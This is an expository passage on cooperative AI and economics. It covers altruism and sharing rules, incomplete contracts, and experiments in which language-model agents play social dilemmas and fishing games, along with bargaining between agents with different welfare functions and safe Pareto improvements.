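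Benjamin finds two main cases in which the result is efficient. In the first, the second mover repays in money, or in something else that transfers payoff between the players at a constant rate. The second mover must also want both players to gain when there is more to share, a property Benjamin calls normality. Suppose a supplier can do work that costs it 100 and is worth 200 to a buyer, and any other amount of work would create less surplus. A buyer that likes equal splits pays 150 afterwards, so each side gains 50. The supplier gets half the surplus whatever it does, so it chooses the amount of work that makes the surplus largest. This result generalises the rotten kid theorem beyond families.

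The result can change when the second mover repays in effort that becomes harder as it does more. Suppose the first agent hands over *a* units of money, and the second returns *r* units of help, which cost it r²/200. Their payoffs are

first agent: r − a

second agent: a − r²/200

The agents' combined gain is largest, at 50, when the second agent provides 100 units of help. Suppose the second agent chooses how much help to return by maximising the product of the two agents' gains. If the first agent hands over 75, the second returns 100 and each gains 25. If the first hands over only 46.4, the second returns 73.2, so the first gains 26.8 and the second 19.6. The first agent gains more by handing over the smaller amount, so it chooses that even though the combined gain falls to 46.4.

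The first agent benefits because the second agent loses less on each extra unit of help when it provides fewer units. The second agent loses about 1 by providing the hundredth unit and about 0.73 by providing the seventy-third, so it passes on a larger share of the total when it provides less help. Benjamin's 2008 version of the paper explains why the agents can't sustain the efficient outcome in such cases. When the total is near its maximum, a small cut in the first agent's contribution barely reduces the total but noticeably raises that agent's share.

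A fairness rule removes this incentive. If the second agent always equalises the two payoffs, the first can increase its own payoff only by increasing the other's as well. In the same example, the first agent's best choice is to hand over 75, and each gains 25. Rules other than an equal split also work if they give both sides more when there is more to share, and if the second mover keeps to them even when another division would leave it somewhat better off. Benjamin's examples include unequal profit shares that are standard in an industry, and a motorist who leaves a dollar for each apple taken from an unattended roadside stall.

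The efficiency results hold if the first mover is self-interested or altruistic, but they can fail if it would accept a lower payoff to come out ahead of the second mover.

In the 2008 model, where the first mover is self-interested, an efficient outcome is always the one the second mover likes best, so efficiency doesn't imply that the two sides have equal influence. An enforceable contract would instead divide the gains according to bargaining power. Benjamin therefore suggests that in many settings contracts may mainly redistribute gains rather than create them.

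### What a designer can control

The order of moves is often easier to change than an agent's values. If a generous agent's counterpart could damage the shared pool, the designer could let the counterpart act first and have the agent make any payment afterwards. If the main risk is that the counterpart will prepare poorly, the designer could fix the amount of help in advance. If both risks are present, one solution is to fix the help for preparation early and hold back a separate final payment.

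Designers can also choose how the agents pay each other. Becker's and Benjamin's results usually fit payment in money better than payment in services, because the cost to the payer of each additional unit of money doesn't rise with the amount already paid. When an agent can only repay in kind, a fixed sharing rule is safer than letting it weigh the two payoffs anew each time. The other agent must know the rule before acting, or the rule won't affect its choice.

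A limit on help must be just as visible, and the agent must be unable to lift it. An instruction to give no more than 33.3 will not encourage saving if the recipient believes a desperate enough plea will raise the figure to 50. But a firm limit also applies when the recipient saves 33.3 as intended and then loses it through bad luck. The altruist would then want to give 50 but could give only 33.3. An exception for bad luck would solve this only if the agreement could distinguish bad luck from a failure to save, and an incomplete contract may be unable to do that.

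## Agreements that cannot cover every case

An incomplete contract is an agreement whose terms cannot distinguish between all the circumstances that affect which action is best. Suppose two firms share a software product, and firm 1's agent decides each month whether to release an update. Nine in ten updates are sound, and releasing one earns each firm 5. The rest are flawed. Releasing a flawed update gives firm 1 a profit of 8, because it skipped the repairs, and gives firm 2 a loss of 58. Holding an update back earns nothing. Firm 1's agent can see a flaw, but nobody can prove it afterwards, so the contract can only base fines on whether an update was released or held.

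No level of fine makes a self-interested agent release only the sound updates. It releases everything if the fine is below 5, only the flawed updates if the fine is between 5 and 8, and nothing if the fine is above 8. Releasing everything is the best of these outcomes, with an average total of 4 a month, compared with 9 if the agent released only the sound updates. An agent with a welfare weight above about 0.14 releases only the sound updates without any fine, because it counts firm 2's loss of 58 from a flawed update.

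Huang and colleagues argue that AI agents will often work under contracts like this one. They conclude that good rules are not enough and that developers must also build agents that value the group's welfare. They support this with a theorem and two sets of experiments.

### The cooperation gap

In their model, a contract sorts possible circumstances into groups and applies one rule to each. They call a group incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its circumstances. Sound and flawed updates together form such a group.

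The cooperation gap is the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the total in the best Nash equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under the contract. With no fine, the gap in the example is 9 − 4 = 5. By the theorem, no admissible contract reduces the gap to zero.

Coarse groups alone don't produce this result. If a flawed update also cost firm 1 money, its agent would hold it back anyway. Even with the original payoffs, a veto clause that is the same for every update could close the gap if firm 2's agent can see the flaw too. That agent would block flawed updates, which cost its firm 58, and allow sound ones, which earn it 5.

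Huang and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call strict incontractibility. It requires that, under every admissible contract, there is a positive probability of circumstances in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. This proves that the average shortfall is positive, because every equilibrium falls short of the best total in those circumstances and no equilibrium can exceed it in any others.

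The assumption therefore contains almost the whole conclusion. The proof adds a minimum size for the gap, which is the smallest loss from any suboptimal outcome multiplied by the probability of the rarest circumstance. In the software example without a veto, this minimum is 10 × 0.1 = 1. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a later simulation study, cites the theorem as proof that no mechanism can eliminate the gap under incomplete contracts, but this claim is too strong because it leaves out the assumption.

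Two lemmas in the appendix are more informative, and give reasons why every contract might fail when an agent always gains by defecting. In the first, a defection leaves exactly the same record as the best action, so any fine or reward applies equally to both and cannot change which one the agent prefers. In the second, penalties are capped below the gain from defecting. For example, an agent that gains 40 by defecting will defect if the harshest possible penalty is 30. Both conditions are plausible, since effort often leaves no trace and a small firm can't pay an enormous fine.

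Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem fails if a contract can cover everything, or if it can provide for unlimited payments for the right outcome. They also discuss a 1999 argument by the economists Maskin and Tirole that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may be able to write a contract that works as well as a complete one. Critics doubt that real parties can make such forecasts or commitments.

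Altruism also helps only if the agents can observe the circumstances that the contract cannot distinguish. An altruist that couldn't see the flaw would have to treat all updates alike. Enough altruism makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria, so the agents won't necessarily reach it.

### A game with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested the idea with language models playing two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, each agent does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but cooperating alone leaves it worse off than not cooperating. They set the games in stories about AI safety, such as one in which two rival companies decide whether to enforce or relax safeguards against misuse of their models.

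In the versions with hidden effort, each agent also chooses how hard to work, and a contract can depend only on whether it cooperates. Their formula for the prisoner's dilemma allows, for example, these payoffs when both agents cooperate:

| | Other works hard | Other slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works hard** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Agent slacks** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

An agent that defects against a hard-working cooperator gets 18 and leaves the other with −8. Without a contract, two self-interested agents defect and get −2 each.

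A contract that forces both agents to cooperate is a large improvement, but it can't secure 10 for each. An agent gets 12 instead of 10 by slacking when the other works hard, and 7 instead of 6 by working hard when the other slacks. In the best equilibrium, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 19 instead of the 20 they would get if both worked hard.

The contract raises the total payoff from −4 under mutual defection to 19, which is 23 of the possible 24 units of gain. This fraction is the same for any payoffs the formula allows, because the formula sets the cost of effort in proportion to the gain from cooperating. In theory, then, hidden effort causes only a small loss. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which both agents randomise and the total averages 16.

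### How much altruism the best outcome requires

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) works out how much agents must care about the group for a best outcome to be a Nash equilibrium. A game's selfishness level is the smallest extra weight (λ) on the group's total payoff that achieves this.

To calculate the selfishness level, we can list every way an agent could gain by departing from the best outcome and divide each gain by the loss to the total. The agent has no incentive to make a given departure if λ is at least as large as its ratio. When there is only one best outcome, the selfishness level is the largest of these ratios.

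| Departure from (10, 10) | Agent's gain | Loss to the total | λ needed to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate but slack | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect and work hard | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Defect and slack | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |

The selfishness level here is 2, which corresponds to a welfare weight of two-thirds. Preventing slacking takes the most altruism because slacking does the least harm to the total. A contract that rules out defection therefore doesn't reduce the altruism needed to reach the best outcome. Agents with less altruism than this may still do well. At a λ of 1, one agent working hard while the other cooperates but slacks is an equilibrium even without a contract, and gives a total of 19.

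### What the language models did

The 27,000 one-shot games used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 4 31B and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model played against a copy of itself. In some games the agents could first negotiate a contract. Some of these contracts had no enforcement. Another model turned the rest into code that could impose fines, transfer payoffs or override an agent's choice to defect.

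Alongside the selfish and prosocial (group-maximising) agents described earlier, a third set got no stated goal. With hidden effort, the percentages of games that reached the best total, averaged over the five models, were:

| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No goal given | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
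| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced code | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Huang and colleagues count a pair that gets 19 out of 20 as a failure in these efficiency figures, so the 38.9 per cent doesn't mean that selfish agents lost 61 per cent of the possible gains. Under enforced code, selfish agents earned 63 per cent as much in the prisoner's dilemma as prosocial agents did without a contract, and 87 per cent as much in the stag hunt.

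Hidden effort does seem to matter, because in versions of the games without it, where a contract could cover every choice, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced code shrank to 16 percentage points and was not statistically significant. But weak contracts also contributed to the losses. Selfish agents under enforced code cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, although the code could have forced them to cooperate every time. One contract negotiated by GPT-4o fined a company for relaxing its safeguards while the other company enforced its own, but imposed no penalty if both relaxed theirs. GPT-4o's selfish agents reached the best total in 0.7 per cent of these games, compared with 60.7 per cent for Gemma's.

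The results for agents with no stated goal are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Without a contract, these agents rarely reached the best total in the prisoner's dilemma. With an unenforced contract that couldn't mention effort, they reached it 88.7 per cent of the time. Altruism with a fixed weight doesn't explain this, because an unenforced contract leaves the payoffs unchanged. A tendency to keep agreements or follow instructions is more consistent with the result. A published prompt for one of these games included an instruction to honour the agent's commitment and follow the agreed terms. So most of the gap under contracts appeared only when the researchers told the agents to be selfish.

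The near-perfect prosocial scores are also less impressive than they look. In the fishing experiments, the prosocial prompt told agents that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, their reward would be 50. An agent with that goal and a list of payoffs only has to find the highest total and trust its copy to do the same. The experiments test whether models can follow a prosocial instruction, not whether training can give them lasting concern for others or how they behave with a moderate welfare weight.

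### Estimating λ from choices

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the models cared about the group when no prompt told them what to value. They used the games without hidden effort or contracts and assumed that each agent usually, but not always, picks the action it prefers. The probability of an action is proportional to

e^(β × expected objective)

where the objective includes λ times the group's total and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. At a β of zero, it chooses at random. Each agent's expected objective depends on how the other plays, so the two sets of probabilities must be consistent with each other, a condition known as quantal response equilibrium. The researchers then searched for the λ and β that made each model's choices across 30 scenarios most likely.

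Suppose cooperating costs an agent 0.2 and raises the total by 0.6, whatever the other does. The agent then cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(0.6λ − 0.2)))

An agent with a β of 5 cooperates 27 per cent of the time if λ is 0 and 88 per cent if λ is 1. But different pairs of λ and β can produce the same behaviour. Cooperating 75 per cent of the time fits both a fairly consistent agent with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 5 and an erratic agent with a λ of 4 and a β of 0.5. Only games with different stakes can distinguish these two agents.

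GPT-4o cooperated in 75 per cent of its prisoner's dilemmas, with an estimated λ of 4.10 and β of 0.50. When β is this low, it is hard to tell from the data how high λ might be, so Huang and colleagues treat 4.10 as a lower bound. The estimated λ was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three models. A negative λ would have fitted GPT-5.4 mini better, but the procedure didn't allow one.

Estimates near zero do not rule out some altruism. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4 reaches 0.36, which corresponds to a welfare weight of 0.26, and the interval for Grok reaches 0.20, a weight of 0.17. Weights that large would noticeably change the bargaining outcomes calculated earlier.

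The method also treats any unselfish cooperation as concern for the total. A model that enforced safeguards because doing so seemed responsible would get a positive λ even if it ignored the other company's payoff. But the prompts may have lowered λ, since the researchers listed the payoffs explicitly to encourage rational play.

### Fishing from a shared lake

In the second set of experiments, five agents fished from a lake for up to 12 months. The lake began with 100 tons of fish, and after each month's catch the remaining stock doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended. The agents could sustain a catch of 10 tons each per month, or 600 tons together over the year. In a second version, the stock multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5 at random. The 900 runs differed in the type of contract and the number of prosocial agents, from none to all five.

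When growth was predictable, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish agents, averaged over all types of contract, and their lakes lasted 4.15 months longer. When growth was random, they caught 109 tons more and their lakes lasted 4.01 months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by only about 30 tons, whether growth was predictable or random. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when growth was predictable and had no clear effect when it was random.

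Enforcing a bad contract can be worse than having no enforcement. When growth was predictable, the agents could have agreed on the ideal catch limit, but they often set limits far too low. Huang and colleagues suggest that such caution would be rational if fishing went on forever. Even then it would be wasteful, because once the lake is full, leaving more than 50 tons adds nothing to next month's stock.

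The agents also rarely corrected their mistakes. When an enforced contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of rounds. Prosocial agents also failed to fix inefficient contracts. In five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents, enforced code and random growth, the lake always survived, but in three runs each agent caught only about a ton a month.

The paper's efficiency measure makes cautious fishing look worse than it is. Selfish groups with predictable growth scored 0.65 under enforced code and 0.84 with no contract, although their lakes lasted longer with the code. Efficiency compares the catch with what the remaining stock could sustain, so a group that emptied the lake in the first month would get a perfect score. The fall in the total catch is better evidence that the enforced contracts did harm.

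Even with enforcement, selfish agents tried to catch more than they should in 28.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 38.7 per cent under unenforced contracts. In a separate test with Grok, the researchers kept the limit at 3 tons and changed only whether the prompt said it would be enforced. Violations fell from 84.7 to 51.3 per cent when agents were told it would be.

Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse. In this game, one could empty the lake alone, since each may try to catch as much as 100 tons. They suggest agents might check each other's code for prosocial instructions before cooperating. Another option is to let agents choose their partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut their links to defectors.

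Both sets of experiments also avoided conflicts between efficiency and fairness, because the highest total always came from an outcome that treated the agents equally. They can't show what agents told to maximise the total would do if that left one of them with nothing.

### When the selfishness level is infinite

Apt and Schäfer find that in a simple model of a shared resource, no amount of concern for the total payoff makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Each agent takes a share s of the resource and earns s(1 − t), where t is the sum of all the shares. The total payoff, t(1 − t), is highest when the agents use half the resource.

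Suppose five agents take 0.1 each. If one takes 0.01 more, it gains 0.0039 and the group's total payoff falls by only 0.0001, so the agent will refrain only if its λ is at least 39. If it takes 0.001 more instead, the required λ rises to 399. The harm to the group shrinks faster than the agent's gain as the extra amount gets smaller, so no finite λ prevents every small excess.

This sounds worse than it is. In the equilibrium that leaves some of the resource unused, the five agents use

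t = (1 + λ)/(1.2 + 2λ)

and achieve 56 per cent of the best total if they are self-interested, 94 per cent at a λ of 1 and 99 per cent at a λ of 4. The selfishness level, like Huang and colleagues' efficiency figure, depends on whether agents reach the exact optimum, so it can be infinite even where moderate altruism removes nearly all the loss.

### Altruism in congestion games

The selfishness level also depends only on whether some equilibrium is best. Huang and colleagues prove that altruism never destabilises an efficient equilibrium that already exists among self-interested agents. But altruism can create new equilibria that are much worse. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010) studied this effect in congestion games, where agents choose among shared facilities that become slower as more agents use them.

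Suppose agents 1 and 2 each have a job to run on server A or B. A job takes 10 minutes if it has a server to itself and 20 if it shares one. Agent 1's data is on A and agent 2's is on B, and transferring the data to the other server adds 15 minutes. Ideally, each agent uses the server that holds its data, so each job takes 10 minutes, for a combined 20.

Now suppose agent 1 starts on server B and agent 2 on server A, so that each job takes 25 minutes. If agent 1 moves to A, the two will share that server, and agent 1's job will take 20 minutes while agent 2's takes 35. A self-interested agent 1 moves anyway. Agent 2 then moves to B, and each job takes 10 minutes. If agent 1 instead has a welfare weight above 0.5, it stays on B, because moving would take 5 minutes off its own job and add 10 to agent 2's. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, so two altruists stay where they are, and their total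 remains 50 minutes.

The usual measure of this danger is the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games in which delays grow linearly with the number of users, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) reports Caragiannis and colleagues' upper bound as

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w)

when all agents have the same welfare weight w. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, define an altruist's objective as a mixture of its own cost and the total cost. The share given to the total is the same as w, because the total already includes the agent's own cost. Apt and Schäfer also cite an upper bound of 2/(1 + w) for the best equilibrium.

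| Welfare weight | Worst equilibrium costs at most | Best equilibrium costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times the optimum | 2 times the optimum |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 1.33 times |
| 1 | 3 times | the optimum |

As altruism increases, the limit on the best equilibrium improves while the limit on the worst gets worse. The server example reaches the limit of 3 if both agents have a weight of 1 and the transfer takes 20 minutes. Both agents are then just willing to stay on the wrong servers, where the jobs take a total of 60 minutes instead of 20. The limits describe the worst cases over all such games, so they don't imply that altruism makes outcomes worse in a typical game.

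Unequal concern might be riskier. The 2011 paper's upper bound rises to 7 when some agents have a weight of 0 and others a weight of 1, though losses may never get that high. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that when delays are more complicated, altruism can leave a game with no equilibrium in which agents choose definite actions.

Huang and colleagues respond that congestion games aren't social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. This is true of the servers, where using A is best for the group if agent 2 is on B, but not if agent 2 is on A. But agents sharing computers, roads or networks will often face congestion games, and a developer can't count on every interaction being a social dilemma.

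A simple contract would help in the server example. If each agent agrees to use the server that holds its own data, neither will want to switch, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Self-interested agents would have chosen the same servers without a contract.

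## Benevolent agents with different measures of the common good

An agent that tries to maximise the group's total payoff has no interest of its own to bargain for. If its counterpart has the same goal and the same beliefs, they have nothing to argue about, though they may still have to coordinate, like the two altruists stuck on the wrong servers. But total payoff is only one possible welfare function, or rule that ranks outcomes for a whole group. Two completely impartial agents can still make incompatible demands because they use different welfare functions.

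### Three ways to divide one unit

Suppose two agents must divide one unit of computing time. The unit is worth 3 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and neither gets anything without a deal. If agent 1 gets a share s, its payoff is 3s and agent 2's is 1 − s.

| Rule | What it maximises | Agent 1's share | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 1 + 2s | all | (3, 0) |
| Nash product | 3s(1 − s) | half | (1.5, 0.5) |
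| Equality | the lower of the two payoffs | a quarter | (0.75, 0.75) |

All three rules are impartial, since none depends on which agent is called agent 1. But if agent 1 follows the sum rule and agent 2 follows the equality rule, agent 1 claims the whole unit and agent 2 claims three-quarters of it, and neither gets anything if both insist.

Agent 2 is also in a stronger bargaining position. It loses nothing by refusing (3, 0), because its equality rule counts only the worse-off party's payoff, which is zero with or without that deal. Agent 1 values the equal split at 1.5, so it would rather accept that than let the talks fail. If we treat the two welfare functions as the agents' objectives, the Nash bargaining solution maximises (1 + 2s)(1 − s) over shares s of at least a quarter for agent 1. The maximum is at s = 1/4, which is the equal split that agent 2 prefers.

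The agents can't easily settle the matter by looking for the correct rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these three rules and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and none of the four has all five of the properties it lists. Unlike the Nash product, the sum depends on the scale used for each party's payoff. If we measured agent 2's payoff in units a quarter of the size, computing time would be worth 4 to it, and the sum would give it everything. The sum can also leave a party worse off when opportunities improve. If computing time were worth only 0.9 to agent 1, agent 2 would get the whole unit, but if that value rose to 3, agent 2 would get none. Equality avoids this second problem but also depends on the scale.

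Impartial rules exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of choosing between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is efficient because agent 2 prefers it, but no impartial rule would select it over the first. Impartial rules also rarely conflict when the parties are in the same position. When two agents divide 100 units of money, maximizing the product of their payoffs and equalizing their payoffs both lead to a 50/50 split, and every full division gives the same sum.

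### The same rule with different beliefs

Suppose both agents maximise the sum, but agent 2 believes computing time is worth 5 to its own principal instead of 1. Each agent then claims the whole unit for its own principal, and an observer could easily mistake them for egoists.

This disagreement is easier to resolve than one between self-interested traders. Both agents want the computing time to go where it is worth most, so they benefit from sharing what they know and have no reason to lie. But sharing evidence won't help if they interpret it differently. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral reasoning as computation with limited resources, argues that agents with the same moral objective can still reach different conclusions.

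### Learning agents trained on rival rules

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when developers train agents separately and then let them meet. In one of their games, both agents choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing B maximises the sum of the payoffs, choosing S equalises them, and tossing a shared coin to choose between B and S maximises their Nash product, giving (3, 1.5) on average.

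In a second game, two agents collect coins on a grid. They can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and each agent can collect certain others alone. Always collecting coins together maximises the agents' total gain, but one agent gains more than the other. A rule that penalises inequality lets the less favoured agent take some coins alone.

In one learning method, a form of tit-for-tat, each agent learned to cooperate as its welfare function recommended and to punish a counterpart that seemed to defect. Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best outcome by either rule. In the grid game, two agents that followed the sum rule scored 0.82, and two that followed the inequality-averse rule scored 0.95. When the first agent followed the sum rule and the second followed the inequality-averse rule, the score fell to 0.12. The agents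 sometimes mistook each other's impartial behaviour for defection and punished it.

But when the rules were swapped, the score was 0.92. This is probably because conflicting rules do the most damage when each agent's rule favours its own side. If the favoured agent is willing to share and the other doesn't ask it to, neither sees a reason to punish the other. *Sharing the Road* (2026) also found that roles matter, in 135 trials in which language models bargained over road space for an automated vehicle and a human-driven one. When only one side had a fairness-oriented objective, the agreement rate differed by 28.9 percentage points depending on which side had it.

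Agents can learn incompatible rules that nobody chose. Stastny and colleagues' other learning method used no explicit welfare function. In the game with B and S, separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to cooperate. Separately trained agents did cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. The agents were small neural networks that knew each other's rewards, so their scores are weak evidence of how often language models would fail.

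### Welfare Diplomacy and later work

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, looked for the same problem in a more complex game. They changed the board game Diplomacy so that players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than military units. Players therefore gain by disarming, if they can trust the others not to invade. Mukobi and colleagues proved that a simplified version, in which two players border the same neutral province, has two efficient equilibria, one for each way of allocating the province, and that each player prefers a different one. They expected similar conflicts in the full game but did not prove it.

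That result shows that the game has rival equilibria, but it doesn't show that the players have rival welfare functions. Their positions are symmetric, so tossing a coin for the province would be fair under any impartial rule. The paper's experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Agents built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved high welfare by disarming together, but other players could easily exploit them.

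Later studies of language models have come closer to testing rival rules. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two agents negotiate over intensive-care beds, ventilators and other hospital resources. They designed the problem so that no allocation would be best by every welfare function. But they gave an ethical framework to only one agent, and even that agent did not consistently follow it. The other agent either had no framework or was given a prompt or documents that made it favour certain demographic groups.

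A model may also follow a different rule in a group than it does alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more willing to break moral norms for the greater good than the same model was alone. A developer who tests an agent in isolation could therefore misjudge which rule it will use when bargaining.

Current agents may also be too compliant for rival rules to cause many failures. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers. Agents that defend their principals' interests more firmly would have more chances to clash.

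### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. Their norm-adaptive agent starts by following one function from its set. If the other agent appears to follow a different function from the set, the first agent picks again instead of punishing it. The first agent still punishes behaviour that fits none of the functions in its set.

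In the computing-time example, agent 1 might accept the sum or the Nash product, while agent 2 accepts equality or the Nash product. They could then agree on (1.5, 0.5). In the grid game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only the inequality-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when both did. In the game with B and S, the agents failed to coordinate only when there was no rule they both accepted.

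A flexible agent follows its counterpart's rule whenever the counterpart accepts nothing else, so each principal has a reason to give its agent a short list of acceptable rules. Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on what agents can achieve without becoming exploitable in this way. If the agents follow their parts of different equilibria, each gets at most the lower of the two payoffs those equilibria would give it. In the game with B and S, the maximum is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, which is worse than either rule's own outcome.

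### Commitments made too early

The agents in these experiments could observe each other and react, but an agent that has already committed itself may be unable to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this can make bargaining fail. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can commit to a bargaining procedure, such as never accepting less than half. It can also gather information about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The second phase begins once both agents know exactly which procedure the other has chosen. They then state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If one has committed to demanding 50 per cent and the other 70, both must take their outside options.

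Agents might also avoid information on purpose. If Alice can't yet commit to the procedure she wants, Bob might commit to a high demand first, hoping she will give way. Alice can discourage this by making sure she won't learn of his commitment. Bob can do the same, and both may then commit without knowing the other's commitment.

DiGiovanni leaves out private information and developers' choices about whether to train agents to be cooperative. A simple game illustrates what concern for the other side would change. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and each must commit to demanding 60 or 40 before it sees the other's choice. Two demands of 60 leave both with nothing, and two demands of 40 lead to an even split. A self-interested agent demands 60 if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will demand 40. If it gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.25 relative to its own, it has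 to be 88 per cent sure, and at a weight of 0.5, 93 per cent. At a weight of 1, it gains nothing by demanding 60.

An agent that cares about its counterpart's welfare therefore has less reason to make a risky commitment. But a counterpart that knows the agent is altruistic will be more confident that the agent will demand 40, and may be more willing to demand 60.

Concern for each other's welfare doesn't help with delays in learning what the other agent has committed to, or with mistaken beliefs. It also doesn't help when the agents commit to different welfare functions, since an agent committed to the sum and one committed to equality would still claim a total of one and three-quarters units of computing time. DiGiovanni lists strong norms of impartiality, written into a document that others can check, as one example of an early commitment. Such norms would rule out demands like (1, 11)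 in the earlier example, but they wouldn't determine which of the three divisions of computing time to use.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on a rule might still agree on what to do when their demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of agents that bargain as before but, if talks fail, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, which they can do without a shared idea of fairness.

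*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that can read each other's code. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting, which happens only if they choose the same slot. The first slot gives their principals payoffs of (3, 1), the second (1, 3), and the third (1, 1). If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, both principals get nothing. A renegotiation program first works out what the two original programs would have done. If they would have chosen different slots, and both renegotiation programs name the same improvement, such as the third slot, the assistants take it. Otherwise they act as the original programs would have.

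The agents could still disagree about which improvement to take. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each agent's program output a set of improvements it would accept, with the set depending on the other agent's program. They prove that, under certain assumptions, agents will prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each agent.

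The value of this guarantee depends on the agents' objectives. When two self-interested agents divide 100 units, each one's least favourite efficient outcome gives it 0, so the guarantee is worthless. If each agent instead gives the other's units a weight of 0.25, it values an outcome where the other gets all 100 units at 25. The guarantee is then as good as both agents getting 20 units, because 20 plus a quarter of 20 is 25. At a weight of 0.5, it is as good as both getting about 33.3.

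When agents have different welfare functions, the guarantee may protect only one of them. In the computing-time example, an agent that judges outcomes by their total would be guaranteed at least 1.5, the total under the equal split, but an agent that judges them by equality would be guaranteed nothing, because (3, 0) is efficient under the two rules and leaves the worse-off party with 0.

### When the improvements work

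Making clashes less harmful can encourage agents to take more risks. Suppose that in the game with demands of 60 and 40, two demands of 60 now led to 20 each instead of nothing. A self-interested agent would then demand 60 if it were 67 per cent sure that the other would demand 40, instead of 80 per cent. Clashes could become more common, and the change would no longer be safe. One condition DiGiovanni considers is therefore that an agent must make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had refused to take part.

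Other agents must also be able to check this, which requires knowing how a program would have behaved in situations that never arose. The 2025 proof also assumes that agents commit independently and don't expect others to punish them for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda treats these assumptions as open questions. It also calls for revising the 2025 paper's main algorithm, because the current version offers a fallback unconditionally, which makes it exploitable.

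Another approach is to replace the original game with a less harmful copy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
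| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Every payoff in the copy is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same strategic reasons for each choice and should play the same way. But no outcome is worse for either player than the same outcome in the original game. The players implement the copy by committing to actions and side payments in the original game. This is possible because player 2 has a third option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. A self-interested player 2 would never concede without a side payment, so the option doesn't affect play in the original game.

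This reasoning can fail when agents are altruistic. If player 2 has a welfare weight above one-third, it prefers conceding to swerving when player 1 dares, so the third option matters. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the copy halves only player 1's payoffs before adding a constant. An altruistic player 1 would then act as if its welfare weight had doubled. A copy built from material payoffs may not preserve altruists' behaviour, so designers need to build it from the agents' objectives.

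### Surrogate goals

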